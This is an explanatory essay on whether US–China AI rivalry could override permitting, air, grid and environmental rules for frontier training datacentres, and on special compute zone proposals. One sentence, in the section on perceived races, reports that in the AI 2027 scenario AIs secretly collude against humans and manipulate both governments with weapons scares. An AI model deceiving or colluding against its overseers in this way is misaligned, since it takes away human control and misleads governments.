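# Could National Competition Override Regulatory Barriers to AI Training? The Manhattan Project Analogy and Special Economic Zones for AI

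## The rules that apply to frontier AI training

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Companies need permission to build and power the very large datacentres where they carry out these runs. Some forecasters and officials expect, or hope, that rivalry between states will remove the legal obstacles, as war did for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs in the 1940s. A milder proposal is to prepare a few areas for AI training, modelled on special economic zones, which are bounded areas where a government applies different tax, customs, planning or regulatory rules.

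Judging either idea requires knowing which rules exist, who administers them, and what it would take to set one aside. This section starts with the United States because it has most of the largest sites.

### Chips, buildings and power

Training means passing an enormous quantity of data through a model until it has learned the patterns in it. The later use of the finished model is called inference. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has an obvious interest in quicker permits, explains in *Build AI in America* (2025) that the two make different demands on land and electricity. Developers train the largest models mainly inside single datacentres, where they can wire the chips closely together, whereas inference works well on many smaller sites near customers. Training therefore concentrates a great deal of demand in a few counties and on a few electric utilities.

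In mid-2024 the leading datacentres had computing power equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these sites through satellite images and permit records. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current holder is a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, while San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling adds perhaps another fifth, by Epoch AI's usual allowance for Amazon. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about one figure in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

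A site of that size can run many jobs at once, so its capacity overstates the power any one run uses. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database of models to estimate that the largest training run to date drew somewhat over 100 megawatts. In 2025, Anthropic expected a single run to need 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) in 2027 and 5 gigawatts in 2028. Those figures now look high, at least for one location, because the biggest site under construction on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts of computing hardware in 2028.

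### A one-gigawatt site and its approvals

Suppose a developer has an option on 700 acres of private farmland near a high-voltage line and wants to build a one-gigawatt datacentre there. It plans to buy most of its power from the local utility, run gas turbines on the site until the grid connection is ready, and keep diesel generators for blackouts. No federal agency licenses datacentres as such. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) notes that states and localities typically decide where datacentres can be built, and that no federal requirement covers every project.

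The developer goes first to the county, because farmland is usually zoned to exclude industrial campuses and the elected county board has to vote to change that. Whichever way the vote goes, the losing side can challenge it in court. In Stokes County, North Carolina, commissioners approved an 1,800-acre project in January 2026, reversed themselves in April after environmental lawyers alleged procedural errors, and approved a fresh application in September. WHQR's *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project* (2026) reports that environmental advocates have now sued over that approval too. In Loudoun County, Virginia, two developers sued the county for a combined $344 million, according to FOX 5 DC's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*. One of them already had the right to build its datacentres, but the county refused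 the substation that would power them, which has much the same effect as refusing the datacentres.

Frontier developers get no special treatment at this stage. OpenAI is contracting 3.2 gigawatts for a site in Effingham County, Georgia, and by early September 2026 residents had asked a court to declare the zoning invalid (Lee, 2026, *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*). A second complaint, filed in November, alleged fraud and conspiracy in how officials and companies negotiated the deal. No court had ruled on those allegations when IBTimes UK published *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings*. Some states also require their own environmental study, which gives opponents another ground to sue. In Wisconsin, an environmental group has asked a state court to void the permit for a $15 billion data center because it lacked such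 a study (Farah, 2026, *Lawsuit*).

The developer next needs an air permit. The federal Clean Air Act sets the framework, but state and local agencies issue most of the permits, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. The type of permit depends on the site's "potential to emit", meaning what its engines could put out, even if they put out less in practice. A site above a certain threshold is a major source and faces a long review, while a site below it needs only a lighter permit. A developer whose equipment would exceed the threshold can stay under it by accepting an enforceable cap on emissions, an arrangement that Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* describes as the "synthetic minor source".

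Most datacentres have had little trouble with air permits because their only engines were backups. In November 2025 Virginia had more than 660 datacentres and listed 184 existing preconstruction air permits for them, the vast majority for diesel generators. Our imaginary developer would have a harder time because its turbines would run all day. Neighbours can also sue to enforce the Act. WHYY's *Vineland residents plan to sue data center over unpermitted natural gas engines* reports that New Jersey fined a developer in Vineland more than $1 million for running 62 gas generators without a permit, and that a month later a residents' group and the environmental organisation Earthjustice gave notice that they would sue the developer.

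The grid connection involves the most institutions. A site this large would normally connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, and the company that runs that part of the system studies whether the new demand endangers supply. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, explain that the American grid has spare capacity for most of the year, and that the risk of shortage comes on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights. If the study finds a risk at those times, the customer waits for new lines or power plants. A datacentre that agrees to cut its demand during those hours might connect sooner.

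State regulators approve what the utility charges and, usually, where new lines go. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) governs interstate transmission and wholesale power. According to Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*, FERC had never claimed authority over how retail customers connect until June 2026. That month, it told six regional grid operators to defend or rewrite their rules for large users and cited the global race on AI among its reasons. States kept authority over the terms of retail sales, the choice of who may sell power, and all siting and construction, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026). Parties who object to a FERC order can go to a federal court of appeals, while disputes over a state regulator's decision generally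 go to state courts.

State agencies also regulate the site's water withdrawals and discharges. Filling a federally protected wetland requires a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, or from the state for certain waters in Michigan and New Jersey. The Clean Water Act, like the Clean Air Act, lets private citizens sue.

That wetland permit could change the project's legal position, because it is a federal decision. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. It applies to a private datacentre only if the project involves federal land, federal money or a federal permit. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, such projects may also need consultation over endangered species and a review of historic sites. Opponents who think the study is inadequate sue the agency that produced it. If our developer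 stays out of the wetland and takes no federal money, there may be no NEPA review. People who blame NEPA for slow datacentres are often thinking of the power lines, or of projects on public land.

Developers will pursue several of these steps at once. Anthropic says that nearly all of them except the grid connection must be complete before construction starts, so one slow office can delay the whole project. It calls state and local zoning especially onerous, but the survey it cites covered developers of wind and solar farms. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. How much time the rules add is a separate question, and equipment shortages matter there too.

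### Rules on buildings and rules on models

The county reviews noise and traffic, the air agency reviews nitrogen oxide emissions, and the utility reviews peak summer demand, but none of them asks what the computers will be used for. A datacentre that trains a dangerous model needs the same approvals as one that stores photographs. These are all infrastructure rules, meaning rules on building and powering datacentres.

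Model rules apply to the AI system and its developer. They can require the developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, report accidents, admit auditors, or withhold a model that fails testing. The European Union's AI Act contains several of these requirements. National or state legislatures write model rules, which usually apply to the company or to the place where it sells the model, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its chips to a county with looser rules.

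Competition will probably affect infrastructure rules and model rules differently. Infrastructure rules protect identifiable neighbours, who vote locally and have standing to sue. Few people can show a court that an untested model has injured them in particular, so model rules may have weaker defenders. But a government that fears a rival may want to know more about what its own companies' models can do, which pushes towards more rules. Anthropic's paper has a small example of rivalry leading to calls for both fewer and more rules, even within infrastructure. It cites national security to justify relief from zoning and NEPA, and also to justify new cybersecurity requirements for imported grid equipment.

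### Override, fast-tracking and moving away

A government can set rules aside through several kinds of legal act. Here, "override" means those that stop a rule from applying, or stop officials from applying it, on grounds of national competition or security.

An official can waive a rule where a statute already allows it. The Endangered Species Act, for instance, has a national security exemption, though Anthropic notes that a project can use it only after the consultations the Act requires. Emergency statutes offer similar powers. A legislature can also write a new exemption into law or repeal the rule. Anthropic suggests a narrow NEPA exemption for datacentres on federal sites, modelled on one that Congress passed for semiconductor plants.

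Pre-emption occurs when national law displaces state or local law. This form of override matters most for a site like the imaginary one because so much of its paperwork is local, but it can be hard to use. For example, FERC has a "backstop" power to approve some interstate power lines when a state will not, but only inside areas that the Department of Energy has designated. The department had not finalised any such areas as of December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

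The last form is deliberate non-enforcement, in which officials leave a rule in place but choose not to enforce it. Anthropic describes something similar in China, where it says many local officials skirt environmental reviews or shirk enforcement. This is less dependable in the United States, because neighbours can sue even if an agency doesn't act. If New Jersey had ignored those 62 generators, Vineland residents could still have gone to court.

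Fast-tracking leaves the underlying standard in force and shortens or reorders the approval. In May 2026 EPA proposed to redefine when construction "begins", so that builders could start some work before they have an air permit; on 1 October it still listed the change as a proposal. The emission limits would not change. Other cases are harder to classify. S&P Global reports on an EPA plan to drop the federal requirement that states give notice and hold hearings before they issue minor-source permits. The emission thresholds would also stay the same, but residents who want to object would lose the federal guarantee of a hearing, the part of the process useful to them. NEPA is also hard to classify because it requires a study but no particular outcome, so an agency that shortens the study far enough removes most of what the law demands.

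A developer can also avoid rules without changing them by moving to another county, another state, or a regulatory haven, which is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by permitting what others restrict. Building on federal land can change which rules apply without a move to another country or even another county. A datacentre on a leased military site needs no local zoning approval, though it does need a NEPA review. Anthropic recommends replacing local zoning with federal review because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power to speed up a county's.

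### Three questions and four views

The argument over competition and AI training conflates three questions: whether governments will remove the barriers, whether removing them would speed up training, and whether governments should do it. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the other two. A president might waive every rule he or she legally can, only for the project to be held up by a missing electrical transformer. In that case, the permit was never the binding constraint, meaning the one obstacle whose removal would bring completion forward. Removing the barriers could also speed up training as intended and still be a bad idea.

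Four views dominate the debate. Some people expect rivalry, especially between the United States and China, to grow so intense that governments override legal barriers, as Washington did to build the atomic bomb. Advocates of fast-tracking want governments to remove some of these barriers deliberately and lawfully, through quicker reviews and special compute zones, where sites, power and permits are prepared for large AI datacentres. Others think law and local politics will continue to constrain AI projects, because courts, states and residents can each block or delay them and have done so. Still others think racing is a mistake, because hurrying to beat a rival makes the outcome worse for everyone, including the winner.

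The first and third of these four views are conflicting forecasts. The other two are mainly about what governments ought to do, so a person can campaign for compute zones while expecting the county boards to win, or can think the barriers are certain to fall and dread it.

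## The view that rivalry will remove the barriers

### Shulman's haven argument

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, made the economic case for this forecast in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He described a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, and comparably capable robots. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that anyone could build such an economy, because it might need thousands of new nuclear plants every few months and the world now struggles to finish a dozen a year.

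Shulman agreed that rich countries hold construction back. In New York and San Francisco, legal limits have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of building. But the gains from an AI economy would be enormous compared with the modest gain a city gives up by refusing apartments. Some places, such as China and Dubai, already let builders put up whole cities quickly. If the United States refused the construction that would bring incomes of a million dollars a head, and the United Arab Emirates could multiply its own income a hundredfold by allowing it, Shulman thinks the Emirates would go ahead. One regulatory haven could start the new economy, and its wealth, and possibly its military dominance, would then push stricter countries to loosen their rules.

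Regulators held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops, even though some countries permitted both. Shulman thinks these are poor comparisons for AI because one permissive country could capture little of the benefit. France got cheap electricity from its reactors but couldn't supply the whole world, and no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. An AI economy could start in one region and spread through trade. For the military side, he prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, since every major power either built them or was protected by an ally that had them.

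But the alliance option weakens the last step of his argument. A country protected by an American AI programme could keep its own strict rules, much as most NATO members have never built their own nuclear weapons.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that the great powers could slow AI development significantly if they found a way to limit each other's fear of a sudden military advantage. He is willing to debate whether the chance of a regulatory slowdown is 10% or 90%, but he rejects the idea that zoning fights in a few rich cities show that states would forgo something like a second Industrial Revolution.

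### Regulation as an obstacle to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make the same nuclear comparison. They ask whether AI could push world economic growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times what is normal in rich countries, and they treat regulation as a serious reason it might not. They think this objection looks stronger than it did a decade ago because training now depends on a vast amount of hardware, which is hard to hide. Governments could restrict training runs above about 10^27 computing operations and expect to enforce the limit "for some time". They could also bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep training data from developers.

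Apart from the military and economic incentives, they doubt that such limits would last mainly because training needs less and less computation. They cite estimates from computer vision that better software halves the computation needed for a given result every 9 or every 16 months. If those rates held, a result that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 1/256 as many in six years at the faster rate, and about 1/23 at the slower one. An inspector looking for gigawatt datacentres would eventually miss such training. Enforcement would then require more and more surveillance across most of the world for decades. They therefore take nuclear arms control as their baseline, where governments coordinate imperfectly and the weapons spread anyway.

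Erdil and Besiroglu still put the odds of explosive growth this century at only about even, and they list the intensity of regulation among their main uncertainties. Their argument also concerns very long restrictions, which would require lasting global coordination. A county can delay one campus for two years without such coordination, and their argument gives no reason to think it would fail.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

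Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the barriers to fall even without a regulatory haven, because one frightened government would be enough to remove them. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this prediction "not normative, but descriptive", though he also thinks the project is the only sane option.

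In his account, AI companies keep producing startling advances until scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. Frightening events follow, perhaps a demonstration of AI helping a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading labs. Officials in Washington ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The labs merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort, working with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the project builds its giant cluster in record time.

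Aschenbrenner knows this sounds unlike Washington, but he points to early 2020, when officials were still playing down Covid a few weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects the response to AGI to be just as late and clumsy, as the wartime bomb programme was at first. The Covid response is good evidence that a frightened government can spend and act quickly, but it is weaker evidence about permits, because an appropriation doesn't rezone farmland or stop a neighbour from suing.

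Aschenbrenner has a better record on electricity so far. Dubach reviewed his forecasts about two years later in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that his emphasis on power over chips had become the industry consensus. Aschenbrenner had also argued that only natural gas could run the largest American cluster, despite cloud companies' climate promises. But Dubach reports that the wait for large gas turbines has reached six years, and a president cannot shorten that wait by waiving regulations.

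The political half of the forecast hasn't come true yet. The leading labs are still separate companies, and Congress hasn't approved trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner's dates leave some time for both, but they depend on how soon AGI arrives. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's timeline rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny.

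Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a unified, government-led national project could, by the end of 2027, reach a training scale that Epoch AI had previously studied as a prospect for the end of the decade. The yearly cost would be a smaller share of GDP than NASA's was during the Apollo programme. Pooling the country's computing power under one organisation would alone bring progress forward by about a year.

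### The zones and seizures of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They meant it as a prediction, though they hope it doesn't come true. They have since stressed that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

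China builds the first zone in the story. In mid-2026 it creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with an enormous datacentre and secure housing for researchers, and sends more than 80% of its new AI chips there. By August 2027 the zone draws 4 gigawatts, according to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, well above what Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach in 2028. But when the zone first has enough power for the world's largest single cluster, China is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it, and in August 2027 it still has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, against 70% for American companies. Even in a scenario written by people who expect a race, China is held back by a lack of chips, not a lack of permission.

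The American government in *AI 2027* mostly helps OpenBrain in quieter ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president to stop the company, while the White House can cut red tape for it and pre-empt state laws. In August 2027 officials also plan what to do if America's lead is in danger. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to take datacentres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

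According to the notes, consolidation would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. In the scenario's alternative ending, it is possible because they cooperate. They file no lawsuits, accept token payments for their computing power and get places in OpenBrain's new governance structure. This may well be how it would go, but it removes the legal obstacle by buying off the people with the best grounds to sue, and there is no obvious way to do that with every neighbour of every datacentre.

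The special economic zones appear in 2028, in the ending where the race continues, and are for robot factories and laboratories rather than AI training. By then, OpenBrain's model is far more capable than any human. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up networks of zones where AI does the central planning and "red tape is waived". By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month, and in 2029 more open around the world. So the boldest waiver in the scenario comes after the decisive training runs, when investors and workers can already see how much money there is to be made.

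### The arithmetic of one haven

On the view that one haven is enough, a frontier training run can go ahead if at least one jurisdiction permits it. If N jurisdictions could each host the run, and each independently permits it with probability p, then the probability that all of them refuse is (1−p)^N. The probability that at least one permits it is therefore 1−(1−p)^N.

| Chance that each jurisdiction permits | 10 jurisdictions | 20 jurisdictions | 50 jurisdictions |
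|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If twenty jurisdictions each have only a 10% chance of permitting AI training, the chance that at least one will permit it is 88%. To lower that to 50%, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 97%. This is why a patchwork of national restrictions looks so weak to Shulman.

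But governments don't decide independently. They sign treaties and pressure their allies, and a bad enough accident would frighten all of them at once. Suppose half the time some common cause makes all twenty refuse, and the other half each independently has a 20% chance of agreeing. Each jurisdiction's chance is still 10% overall, but the chance of a haven drops from 88% to 49%, and adding more jurisdictions can't raise it above 50%. If all twenty always decided alike, the chance of a haven would be 10%.

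One state's control of the chips can similarly reduce the chance of a haven. Suppose this state has a 30% chance of letting havens buy them. If it makes a single decision for all countries, the chance of a haven falls from 88% to 26%. If it decides independently for each country, each of the twenty has a 3% chance of both permitting the run and getting the chips, and the chance of a haven is 46%.

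These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show which facts would matter. A few large powers could make small havens unnecessary. If the United States and China each had an independent 70% chance of permitting frontier training, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of them would permit it. If those two governments made an agreement, their decisions would no longer be independent, and the agreement could matter more than the choices of a dozen smaller countries.

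The formula also gives only the chance that at least one jurisdiction permits frontier training, which is very different from the chance that a particular one, such as Georgia or Germany, waives its own rules.

### Whether training can move

A haven can put pressure on others only if developers are able to go there, which is often technically possible. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that developers can choose sites for training clusters according to where power is available. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that governments able to shorten approvals will have a lot of freedom in the bargains they strike with datacentre developers, which fits Shulman's picture. But speed is only one attraction. The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for the same Carnegie paper also includes construction and hardware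 costs, revenues and taxes.

The bigger problem is that intense rivalry makes it harder for companies to move training abroad. *Situational Awareness* calls for building the trillions of dollars of new clusters in the United States and protecting them against sabotage and attack. A government that regards frontier models as weapons won't want its companies to train them in another country. It might even stop them from training at home, in which case rivalry would have produced a near-total ban for companies outside the government's own project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody outside that project could carry out a frontier run.

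So the haven argument works best when competition is moderate and countries court the same investors but don't much fear one another. If that fear grows, rivalry puts pressure on each country's domestic rules, and the forecast has to rely on Aschenbrenner's mechanism.

### Whether anyone can see the gains

Shulman argues that restrictive countries will change their minds when they see a neighbour getting extremely rich from AI. But frontier training has to happen before that wealth appears. A county board voting on a datacentre in 2026 has to decide based on an industrial building, some tax revenue and a forecast of that wealth.

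Datacentres don't always bring in much tax revenue. The AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* reports that the few states to have calculated their return on datacentre sales tax exemptions lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they spend. AI Now is a critic of the industry, and the figure covers only one type of tax break, but voters can still notice that the profits are going elsewhere. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) reports that local opposition helped to block or stall 48 American projects worth $156 billion in 2025. The institute supports these campaigns, and its total combines delays with defeats, so it doesn't show how much training capacity was lost. Still, it makes it hard to believe that the promise of AI wealth is already overcoming local objections.

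Support for construction depends on who gets the money as well as how much there is. A government that controls the land and collects much of the revenue has a strong reason to approve construction, but a resident of Effingham County may get the noise while shareholders in California get the returns. The Carnegie Endowment recommends reserving quick reviews for projects that offer something in return, such as clean energy, investment in the grid or tax commitments. That would give residents a gain they could see now, though the developer would be paying to get past the barrier rather than the government removing it.

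### Access to chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes the current path to more capable AI as amassing specialised chips in massive datacentres. A haven with power and buildings but no chips could not follow this path. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that companies make and package most AI chips in Taiwan, and that moving this work to the United States would take years. A would-be haven therefore depends on chips that mostly come from Taiwan and are often subject to American export restrictions, which is why the Gulf's new campuses need American licences.

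This premise weakens the simple version of the formula most, because twenty permissive governments aren't twenty independent chances if most of them need the same export licence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman cites export controls as a sign of the fear that makes cooperation between the great powers so hard. The controls also let one of those powers decide where the havens will be. More efficient training of the kind Erdil and Besiroglu describe would weaken that control over time, since a country could do more with fewer or older chips, but it wouldn't help much in a race to build the very largest model.

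### Real and perceived races

A government acts on what it believes about its rival, so a perceived race may be enough to change the rules. Fear of a German bomb drove the United States to build its own. In *AI 2027*, the weapons scares that lead to the special economic zones come from AIs that have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans on both sides.

Comparisons with China already appear in ordinary policy arguments. Anthropic supports its case for quicker permits by comparing the more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in a year with the several dozen added in the United States. China's figure covers its whole economy, and most of that power won't be used for AI, but the comparison is still effective with legislators. Another article by CNAS (2025) argues that the government may have to put AI's energy needs ahead of other uses, and mentions existing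 powers that would allow this, including one to override state decisions on transmission lines. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* interprets federal policy as suggesting that the national security label could help a datacentre get favourable treatment even if the project falls short of the size requirement.

None of this depends on China being close to AGI, or even trying very hard to build it. A perceived race can therefore produce waivers sooner than a real one, before anyone has grown rich from the technology. But it can't create the other pressures in Shulman's argument, because an imaginary lead doesn't make a rival wealthier or give other countries anything to copy. Officials who waive a rule because of a threat will also have to keep persuading judges and voters that the threat exists during the years it takes to build the site.

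## The case for fast-tracking and special compute zones

Advocates of special compute zones want governments to choose a few places early, get power and permits ready there, and require AI companies to give something back for the time they save. A government that waits for a scare before easing the rules on AI training will waive them in a hurry, and will probably ask for little in return.

### The Institute for Progress plan

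The most detailed American plan comes from the Institute for Progress, which wants the federal government to prepare regions where companies can quickly build training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. Together, these clusters would eventually reach tens or hundreds of gigawatts nationwide. When the plan appeared in early 2025, a 5-gigawatt cluster would have been about fifty times larger than the biggest in operation. Five gigawatts is still more than twice what Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach in 2028.

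The president would first appoint a "czar" to coordinate the federal agencies and lead a search for sites. The best candidates are federal land, where counties have little control, and places with nuclear plants, good geothermal resources or coal plants close to retirement. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by the institute's Tim Fist on rebuilding.tech, explains that concentrating on a few regions reduces the number of parties that have to agree and lets public and private investors share the cost of the electrical infrastructure.

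Old coal sites already have high-capacity grid connections, but they are small compared with a 5-gigawatt cluster. The 74 American coal plants due to retire by the end of 2029 have a combined capacity of 35 gigawatts, or less than half a gigawatt each on average. One cluster would need more than ten plants of that size, so a zone needs new power plants as well.

Federal finance is meant to get those plants built. The institute calculates that an H100 chip and its share of the datacentre cost about $11,250 a year over a four-year life, while the electricity costs about $550. On those figures, leaving the roughly 1.4 million chips at a one-gigawatt site idle for a month would waste about $1.3 billion, compared with a monthly electricity bill of about $66 million. AI companies can therefore afford to pay well above the market price for power. They have been much less willing to pay upfront for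 a new type of power plant that might be finished late or not at all. NuScale, the first company to get a small modular reactor design approved in the United States, lost its deal with a group of Utah utilities after rising costs led it to ask for about 50% more per unit of electricity.

Federal loans would shift some of that risk to the government. The money would also need to come sooner, because a reactor developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing before the government is allowed to release any of it. The institute proposes exempting design and similar early steps from NEPA review because this work barely disturbs the land.

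It would also use the Defense Production Act to put datacentre orders for turbines and transformers at the front of suppliers' queues. A zone would get its equipment sooner, but other buyers would wait longer unless factories increased output.

The permitting proposals range from mild to drastic. The mildest is the categorical exclusion, which lets an agency skip a detailed NEPA study for a type of project that rarely does much harm. More than 99.5% of federal highway projects used one in fiscal year 2022, and other environmental laws still applied to them. In the most drastic proposal, the institute suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow the government to waive NEPA altogether for high-priority sites and pre-empt local zoning and state environmental rules. It admits that waiving NEPA would break with current practice. It also suggests keeping environmental studies of classified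 projects secret, which would make it harder for opponents to sue.

These last proposals are overrides, though the plan presents them as ways to streamline permitting. They also depend on legal powers that courts may read more narrowly than the institute does.

### The exchange of permits for security

In return for this help, AI companies would have to protect their models against the best state-backed hackers. A model costs far less to run than to train, so a rival that stole one could get much of the benefit of a 5-gigawatt cluster without paying to build the cluster.

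The institute thinks companies underinvest in security because they are racing one another. If one developer slows down to vet its staff and secure its hardware, it bears the whole cost and may lose its lead, while the country gets much of the benefit. Requiring every developer in a zone to take the same precautions would reduce that disadvantage, and quicker access to power would help offset the expense.

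In a submission to the Trump administration, the Institute for Progress (2025) named some of the standards it had in mind, including the Pentagon's strictest cybersecurity certification for contractors. It warned that existing standards aren't enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers, so the government would also have to help directly, for example by screening personnel and testing datacentres for weaknesses.

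Attaching security conditions to the zones is the most attractive part of the plan, but it only works if companies need a zone. A developer that can get land and power just as quickly elsewhere can refuse the conditions. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle passed a gigawatt without a special compute zone. General fast-tracking, such as President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, further weakens the government's bargaining position by offering quicker federal permits outside any zone.

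Enforcement is also harder once the datacentre is running, because a company needs its construction permits only once but has to keep its models secure for years. The institute cites the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor plants, which lets the Commerce Department reclaim money from companies that break their conditions. A federal loan could work the same way. If a company takes only the quicker permit, the government has less to withdraw later, unless it is willing to close a site it considers vital to national security.

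### Plans from OpenAI, Anthropic and Europe

In a November 2024 blueprint, OpenAI (2024) proposed "AI Economic Zones". The blueprint lists the Manhattan Project among the American infrastructure projects OpenAI wants to emulate. State and federal governments would create the zones together, giving states a reason to approve datacentres and power plants faster. The blueprint doesn't specify which standards would change, if any. States that subsidise a project could require that a share of its computing power go to their public universities, so Kansas, for example, might set up a centre for AI in farming. GZERO Media (2025) reports that OpenAI repeated the proposal in its economic blueprint the following January.

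OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) asks for more federal help, including priority orders for scarce equipment and loan guarantees for AI companies that buy American-made chips. OpenAI offers to reduce its electricity use when grid demand peaks, which could spare other customers the cost of some new infrastructure. OpenAI is one of the companies that would benefit most directly from cheaper loans and quicker deliveries.

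Anthropic proposes leasing selected military and Energy Department land for datacentres, which would have much the same effect as a special compute zone, though Anthropic doesn't call it one. Its main addition is a "programmatic" NEPA review, in which agencies study the general effects of AI datacentres before anyone has chosen a site. Each later review could then rely on that work and cover only what is specific to its site. Anthropic wanted these reviews finished by June 2026 so that datacentres could open by early 2028. It also wants the Energy Department to take over approval of some short power lines from state regulators, with developers rather than ordinary customers paying for the lines.

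Anthropic needs these sites for its own training runs, and neither its report nor OpenAI's two blueprints include commitments from developers on model security. The think tanks propose considerably more commitments from AI companies than the companies themselves do, which matters if officials use a company's proposal as their starting point.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, submitted *AI data centres in Europe* to the European Commission for a planned law on cloud computing and AI. It proposes an EU regulation that would require most Member States to create at least one zone. Each zone would start with 200 megawatts of power and grow to between 500 and 1,000 by 2030, so even the largest would have only a fifth of the power of one cluster in the Institute for Progress plan.

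A developer would apply through a single office, which would have 180 days to decide. If the authorities missed the deadline, the project would be approved automatically. They would judge each project against conditions published in advance, which the Centre for Future Generations says could include noise limits at the zone's boundary and water efficiency standards. Governments would complete a comprehensive environmental assessment when they chose the zone, which would preferably be on old industrial land.

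| Plan | Who designates the site | Rules eased | Rules kept | Asked of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Federal government, led by a czar | NEPA and endangered species rules; possibly state and local rules | Clean Water Act and nuclear oversight, at least under the milder options | Security against state-backed attackers |
| OpenAI | State and federal governments together | Slow permits and approvals; details left open | Not specified | A share of computing power for public universities, if a subsidising state requires it |
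| Anthropic | Federal government, through leases of its land | State and local zoning; NEPA review | Clean air, wetland and endangered species laws, with some possible exemptions | Payment for new power lines; no model-security duties |
| Centre for Future Generations | Member States, under an EU regulation | Case-by-case decisions and open-ended deadlines | Environmental and technical conditions set in advance | Clean-power plans, environmental reporting and security matched to the use |

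All four proposals would ease only planning and other infrastructure rules, leaving rules on AI models in place. Those from the Institute for Progress and the Centre for Future Generations would also add duties. Under the European plan, training a large foundation model would require stronger security than most commercial work, including tests in which specialists try to break in. Someone who wants strict regulation of AI models could therefore support these zones. They differ greatly from the zones in *AI 2027*, where both governments waive red tape for AI-run factories.

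The European case for speed relies partly on doubtful comparisons. The Centre for Future Generations says that permits for a European datacentre often take more than 48 months, whereas xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got its Colossus datacentre running in about four. But xAI had bought an abandoned factory with most of its permits already in place, as the Centre acknowledges in an endnote. Spain is a better precedent. The Centre cites an Energy Transitions Commission estimate that simpler environmental assessments halved permitting times there. The simpler assessments were mainly for solar farms in places with few environmental risks, though, and solar farms don't need hundreds of megawatts from the grid.

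### Keeping training in democracies

Supporters also argue that if democracies make building too difficult, companies will train their models somewhere else. The Institute for Progress points to Gulf states with cheap energy and sovereign wealth funds that can pay much of the initial cost. OpenAI warns that investment will otherwise go to projects backed by China. Fist adds the military argument that if companies develop the best models in the United States, the government can withhold those models' capabilities from its adversaries.

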